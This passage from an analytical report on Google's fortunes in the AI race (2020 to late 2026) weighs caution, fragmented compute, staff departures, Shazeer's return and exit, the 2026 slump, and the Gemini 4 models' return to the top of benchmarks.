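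Fear of losing search advertising also poorly explains what Google refused. Access for outside researchers and a place in the Google Assistant would have taken little from that business, since the Assistant already answered questions aloud without showing a page of results. Google also used language models in Search itself. It had used BERT there since 2019, and Fortune (2025) reported that it put Gemini 3 into Search on the day of the model's release in November 2025. Fear for advertising may have made caution easier to agree on, but on this evidence it was a minor cause. Once ChatGPT threatened Search directly, the same fear gave Google a reason to hurry.

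### Compute and staff split among many projects

David Luan ran engineering at OpenAI while it built GPT-2, led Google's work on large language models for about a year, and co-founded Adept in 2022. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he recalls waking up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3. He assumed that Google would get there first, because it had far more computing power and Shazeer had been talking about trillion-parameter models since 2017.

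Once inside Google, Luan found out why it hadn't. Google Brain shared out its chips through an internal market, the "Brain Credit Marketplace", where researchers spent credits on chips at prices set by supply and demand. This suited a laboratory where small groups of friends wrote papers, but it was a terrible way to train one enormous model, because anyone who tried had to persuade "19 or 20" colleagues to stop working. Luan thinks Google should have given Shazeer half of its AI chips and would then have "destroyed" OpenAI.

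Luan was promoting his own start-up when he argued for focus, and his account best fits the years up to 2021. By April 2022 Google had trained PaLM with about eight times GPT-3's compute, so its internal market for compute no longer prevented a large training run. Google Brain and DeepMind were still separate laboratories at that point.

Dean discussed that later period in a May 2026 interview alongside Gemini's other leaders, when he was still Google's chief scientist (The Transcript Desk, *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*). Dean had been helping to steer PaLM and PaLM 2, while Oriol Vinyals led similar work at DeepMind. Dean wrote a half-page memo arguing that it was silly to fragment their ideas and compute, and that they should build a single model together. The name Gemini, Latin for twins, refers to the two laboratories. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who came from DeepMind,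 added that AI research had once been academic exploration, in which how a team was organised hardly mattered, but had come to need "a focused operation".

They were celebrating their own project at a product launch, so their account is probably somewhat polished. But Dean had run Google's AI division while its efforts were divided, so the memo in effect criticizes his own leadership. The timing also supports his account. Vinyals dates the start of Gemini to early 2023, and by December the combined team had a model about level with GPT-4. The team used DeepMind's Chinchilla method to decide how much text to train its largest model on, which the PaLM team hadn't been able to do.

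This evidence cannot show how much of the recovery came from pooling resources and how much from trying harder, because ChatGPT brought urgency, money and the attention of Google's founders in the same months as the merger. Still, the divided-resources explanation addresses why a company with so many chips and researchers had the weaker model in 2023, which the caution explanation does not.

### The loss of researchers

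Brin also gives the best testimony that people mattered. He told the Stanford audience that OpenAI had the "super smart insight" to run with the Transformer, and that "it was also our people like Ilya who went there to do that". Ilya Sutskever left Google Brain for OpenAI in 2015, two years before the Transformer paper, and was not one of its authors. If any one departure from Google changed the history of language models, it was probably his. Luan likewise credits much of OpenAI's early conviction about scale to Sutskever, who constantly insisted that data centres would one day cover the world.

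Another of Luan's remarks could support the argument that losing the eight mattered. He says a lot of the knowledge needed for very large models comes only from training them, and much of it never gets published. OpenAI had such knowledge by 2023 and used it to predict parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Losing Kaiser, who was by then at OpenAI, and Shazeer, who had worked on Google's largest models, could therefore have hurt Google.

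Google refused the releases before Shazeer left, which is evidence against the departures being the main cause. He also wanted to train much larger models but, according to Luan, never got the chips. Google's caution and divided compute delayed its models and also gave its most ambitious researchers a reason to leave. The departures and the delay would therefore have occurred together even if the departures did no damage.

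Even if the departures were an effect of Google's delay, they could also have prolonged it. Had they stayed, the researchers might most obviously have sped up the release of a chatbot. Character.AI opened its own to the public in September 2022, less than a year after Shazeer and De Freitas left Google and two months before ChatGPT, so they could clearly build one quickly. But they had already built one at Google and lacked permission to release it.

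Google could still use much of what the departed researchers had contributed to its models. Gemini 1.0 is a Transformer, and it uses multi-query attention, which Shazeer published in 2019 and which remained available to Google after he left. A Transformer runs many attention operations side by side, and normally each one stores its own keys and values for all the earlier text. In multi-query attention, they share a single set. With 64 operations, this cuts the stored keys and values to a sixty-fourth, which makes a big model much cheaper to run.

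Cohere, Adept and Character.AI each had at least one of the eight Transformer authors among their founders, but none of them took the lead in the Epoch Capabilities Index from GPT-4. Anthropic did, and none of the eight had gone there. The three start-ups had a small fraction of Google's compute, so this doesn't show what the same people would have done with more, but it does suggest that compute was harder to replace than they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apparently thought Google had what it needed even after the eight had left. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (2025), he said that Google could have smashed OpenAI if it had taken the company seriously in 2023.

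Google's most plausible loss when Shazeer left in 2021 was an advocate for building one very large model. He had argued for this for years, and if he had stayed, Google might have pooled its compute before ChatGPT forced it to, which could have saved months. But even with Dean, who had far more authority, running the AI division throughout, the two laboratories did not combine until 2023.

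## Shazeer's return, the 2026 slump and Gemini 4, August 2024 to December 2026

On August 2, 2024, a day after Gemini 1.5 Pro took first place in the Arena, Google announced that Noam Shazeer was coming back. Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired Shazeer, De Freitas and part of their research team, but it did not buy the start-up, which carried on without them. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, puts the reported payment at $2.7 billion and writes that Shazeer is thought to have made hundreds of millions of dollars from it.

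Google then made Shazeer a co-lead of Gemini. *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (Dey and Cai, 2026) describes him as widely credited with helping Gemini close the gap on ChatGPT. The size of the payment shows that Google's leaders wanted him back. It is weaker evidence of how much his absence had hurt Google, because the money also paid for a licence and a team, and kept that team away from competitors.

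### First place again in 2025

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that reasons at length before it answers, reached the top of the Arena in March 2025. Gemini 3 Pro followed in November. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, it entered the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in first place, and so did Gemini 3.1 Pro the following February, four points ahead of its closest competitor.

OpenAI declared a "code red" over Gemini 3 three years after Google had declared one over ChatGPT. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, attributes the alarm to Gemini's benchmark results and rapid user growth. Google now had frontier models and a product that threatened ChatGPT.

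Shazeer was a co-lead throughout this rise, which fits the view that losing him in 2021 had hurt Google. But Google already had the top-rated model in the Arena the day before it announced his return. Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals and Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, were also co-leads, and the rankings don't separate Shazeer's contribution from theirs.

### The slump started before anyone left

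Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised to release it the next month. It missed that date and then another in mid-July. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Google discarded several internal candidates because they weren't enough of an improvement on Flash, its line of smaller and cheaper models. This delay had a different cause from the refusals of 2020 and 2021, when Google held back Meena and LaMDA because of the replies they might give the public.

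Shazeer announced on June 17 that he was leaving for OpenAI. Six days later, Kahn wrote that Google's best models often ranked outside the top five on benchmark leaderboards, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and MiniMax. Large models take months to build, so his departure can't have caused that lag.

The lag then grew. In August, Micah Hill-Smith, chief executive of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 2, and it ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis's index.

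Three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously to Nolan, blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise coding. One said the mistake dated from the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals were working on coding and on agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own). A DeepMind employee who worked on model training gave the same explanation in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*. Google's spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve in both areas.

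Test results support the engineers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) includes scores on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests how well a model completes tasks using a computer's command line. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's best model in February, solved about 4% of the tasks. The leading Anthropic and OpenAI models solved around 60%, though they were several months newer.

If the engineers are right, the slump goes back to a choice Google made when all four co-leads were in place. Shazeer's return did not prevent it. Google's worry about its search business explains little about why its chatbot was late, but it may have done more harm in the slump, because it made Google hurry to win at chat when the competition was moving elsewhere.

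Kahn puts more weight on culture. Before he first left Google, Shazeer is thought to have written an anonymous memo, later leaked, that called the company too bureaucratic, slow and averse to risk. Current and former employees told Kahn that the criticism still held. It explains the changes in Google's position poorly, though it may well describe daily life there, because Google had produced the top-ranked model a few months earlier with much the same culture. Companies usually take far longer to change their culture than to repair a neglected skill, which can take only months.

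In the summer of 2026 Google's products were popular, but its models were clearly behind. In the autumn of 2022 its models had been competitive, and what it lacked was a chatbot. Shao reports that developers' and companies' use of its models rose from 16 billion to 22 billion tokens per minute between the first and second quarters of 2026. Hill-Smith argued that Google could do very well overall without the best model, because it also owns the chips, the cloud service and the applications.

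### The departures of 2026

John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic within days of Shazeer's news. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday. But Jumper is known for his work in biology, so his exit is weak evidence about the quality of Gemini.

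The larger change came on August 5, when Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced a reorganization in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. The same day, news broke that Dean was leaving after 27 years at Google. He and Vinyals were starting a company called Discovery Loop with two other senior researchers, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat.

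Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory, reporting directly to Pichai. Constantin (2026) points out in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that he was by then the only Gemini co-lead still at Google. Constantin also cites a Semafor report that Hassabis had been handing Gemini over to Kavukcuoglu for a year. The change in who ran the models therefore looks less abrupt than the announcement.

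Employees told Nolan that frustration at being behind and aggressive recruiting by rivals had contributed to the year's exits, and that some people left because they wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Others told Axios that an April agreement letting the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks came up often in exit interviews, although Google denied that large numbers were leaving over it. Shazeer and Jumper did not publicly explain their decisions.

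The frustration at being behind suggests that, as in 2021, Google's delays caused some of the departures.

### What the hiring data can and cannot measure

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks the movement of technical staff. Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, leaving out managers, executives and interns. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, that had fallen to about two.

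That is a steep fall, and competitors had higher ratios in 2025, at 5.7 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic. Young, fast-growing companies tend to have high ratios because they hire many people and have few long-serving employees to lose. Still, a quarter of those who left DeepMind over twelve months went to Anthropic, so some of the loss strengthened a rival.

Google told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zeki, because the ratio of hires to exits can fall while people leave at a lower rate, if hiring slows more.

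Zeki also found that specialists in language models and multimodal systems (which handle images or sound as well as text) made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners over the same twelve months. Nolan's article calls this a net loss, but the percentages are shares of two groups of different sizes. At two hires per exit, 100 departures come with 200 arrivals:

$$\text{specialists leaving: } 100 \times 0.192 \approx 19 \qquad \text{specialists joining: } 200 \times 0.156 \approx 31$$

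On those figures, DeepMind had a net gain of about twelve specialists for every 100 people it lost. Specialists made up a smaller share of newcomers (15.6%) than of leavers (19.2%), but their number would shrink only if the company made fewer than about 1.23 hires per exit (19.2 divided by 15.6).

A head count also counts a recent graduate the same as Shazeer, so DeepMind could have grown in numbers and still become weaker. Zeki's data rule out a mass exodus that left nobody to build Gemini, but they don't measure the loss of its leaders.

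### A forecast of zero

Two days after the reorganization, the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis published *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, in which Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote that Google would keep releasing models but that its "odds of reaching SOTA [state of the art] again have dropped to zero". They expected GCP, Google's cloud business, to benefit from the laboratory's decline.

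They argued that Google had lost many of its best people in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They said it had silently cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro and was selling computing power to its competitors, with more than a fifth of the AI chips it would ship through the end of 2027 going directly to Anthropic. They also took the departures of Dean and Vinyals as a sign that insiders weren't excited about Gemini 4.

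But Kan and colleagues blamed the decline on a bureaucratic, slow and timid culture, not on the loss of famous researchers. They wrote that the problem "was not Jeff Dean nor Noam Shazeer." In their view, new leaders with a blank slate would have basically zero chance of catching up.

The forecast failed in less than twelve weeks.

### Gemini 4 returns to the top

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as a model for real-world coding, office work and defence against cyberattacks. Argon scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same version of the index. On Terminal-Bench 4, it scored 57%, compared with about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

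Argon and GPT-6 Astra were level overall but had different strengths. On a test of factual knowledge, Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and Astra 63%. Argon declined to answer much more often instead of guessing, and gave wrong answers to only 15% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 51% for Astra. Argon therefore gave 7 or 8 wrong answers per hundred questions, and Astra about 19. Argon also wrote more than twice as much text per task and, without the launch discount, cost more to run.

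Four weeks later Google had the leading model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon first on a new version of the index and second among coding agents, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But models from Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot scored higher than Carbon on a test of long office tasks.

At that point only selected users had access to Carbon. Google released it more widely on November 10, the day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Google therefore held first place in models mainly while most people couldn't yet use Carbon.

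Gemini 4 Neon followed on November 18. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that it ranked third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. As a coding agent, Neon scored 59, one point above both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. That lead is tiny, but it came in the skill that DeepMind's engineers said Google had neglected.

The table lists Google's position and the Gemini co-leads who were still at the company. The positions come from the Intelligence Index, except in June, when they come from several leaderboards.

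| Date | Google's best released models | Position | Co-leads at Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | First | All four |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | First | All four |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash | Often outside the top five | All four until Shazeer's exit |
| Early September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tenth | Kavukcuoglu |
| September 30, 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (selected users) | Level with GPT-6 Astra | Kavukcuoglu |
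| October 28, 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (selected users) | First | Kavukcuoglu |
| November 19, 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Third | Kavukcuoglu |

A model's quality depends on decisions made months before its release. It would therefore be careless to conclude from the table that Google did better after its leaders left, or to blame the slump on Shazeer's exit.

### Explaining the recovery

Google started working on its models' weakness in coding well before the reorganization. Shao writes that, according to The Wall Street Journal, Google had been moving researchers' time and computing power to coding since the beginning of 2026. By April, The Information reported, it had a special coding team, with co-founder Sergey Brin and Kavukcuoglu directly involved. Argon's large gains in coding and agent work came five months later, which is about what one would expect if that effort worked.

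In an interview published on November 29, Kavukcuoglu offered another explanation. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term means that AI systems help researchers design, train and debug the next generation. Google had made a similar claim in September, when it said AI agents working in long loops had helped refine Gemini 3.8 Flash.

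Google DeepMind's own *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, however, found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end. AI was automating some of the work, but people remained involved. More computing power and better organization may therefore have helped Argon more than AI did.

Both accounts can be partly true. If writing and debugging code takes a third of the time needed to develop a model, and AI doubles the speed of that part, the whole project gets only a sixth shorter, because the experiments and training runs take as long as before. AI may also have helped more with the models after Argon, since Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in seven weeks. But the October assessment deserves more weight for Argon itself, which brought Google back to the frontier. It was specifically about that model, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining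 the success of a laboratory he had recently taken over.

Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis saw Google selling chips to Anthropic and mistakenly concluded that Gemini would not have enough computing power. Google could evidently sell many chips and still train a model that reached the frontier.

New leadership explains less than the timing suggests. According to FutureSearch, Alphabet confirmed in July that it had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet". Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it depends on earlier choices about the model's design, size and data. Dean and Vinyals were still at Google in July, and Argon appeared only eight weeks after their exit became public. Kavukcuoglu's reorganized laboratory inherited the basic design, though it could have improved the later stages of training, especially for Carbon and Neon.

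Shazeer's influence is harder to date. His exit became public fifteen weeks before Argon's release, and he may have helped plan Gemini 4 but missed much of its training. The new models are therefore weak evidence that Google could do without the three departed co-leads, for the same reason that PaLM was weak evidence in 2022. They are better evidence that Google could finish and release a leading model after the three left. Kavukcuoglu had been taking over Gemini for a year by then, so an experienced co-lead was in charge of even this recovery. A Gemini model that Google designs and trains entirely after August 2026 would be a fairer test of what it lost.
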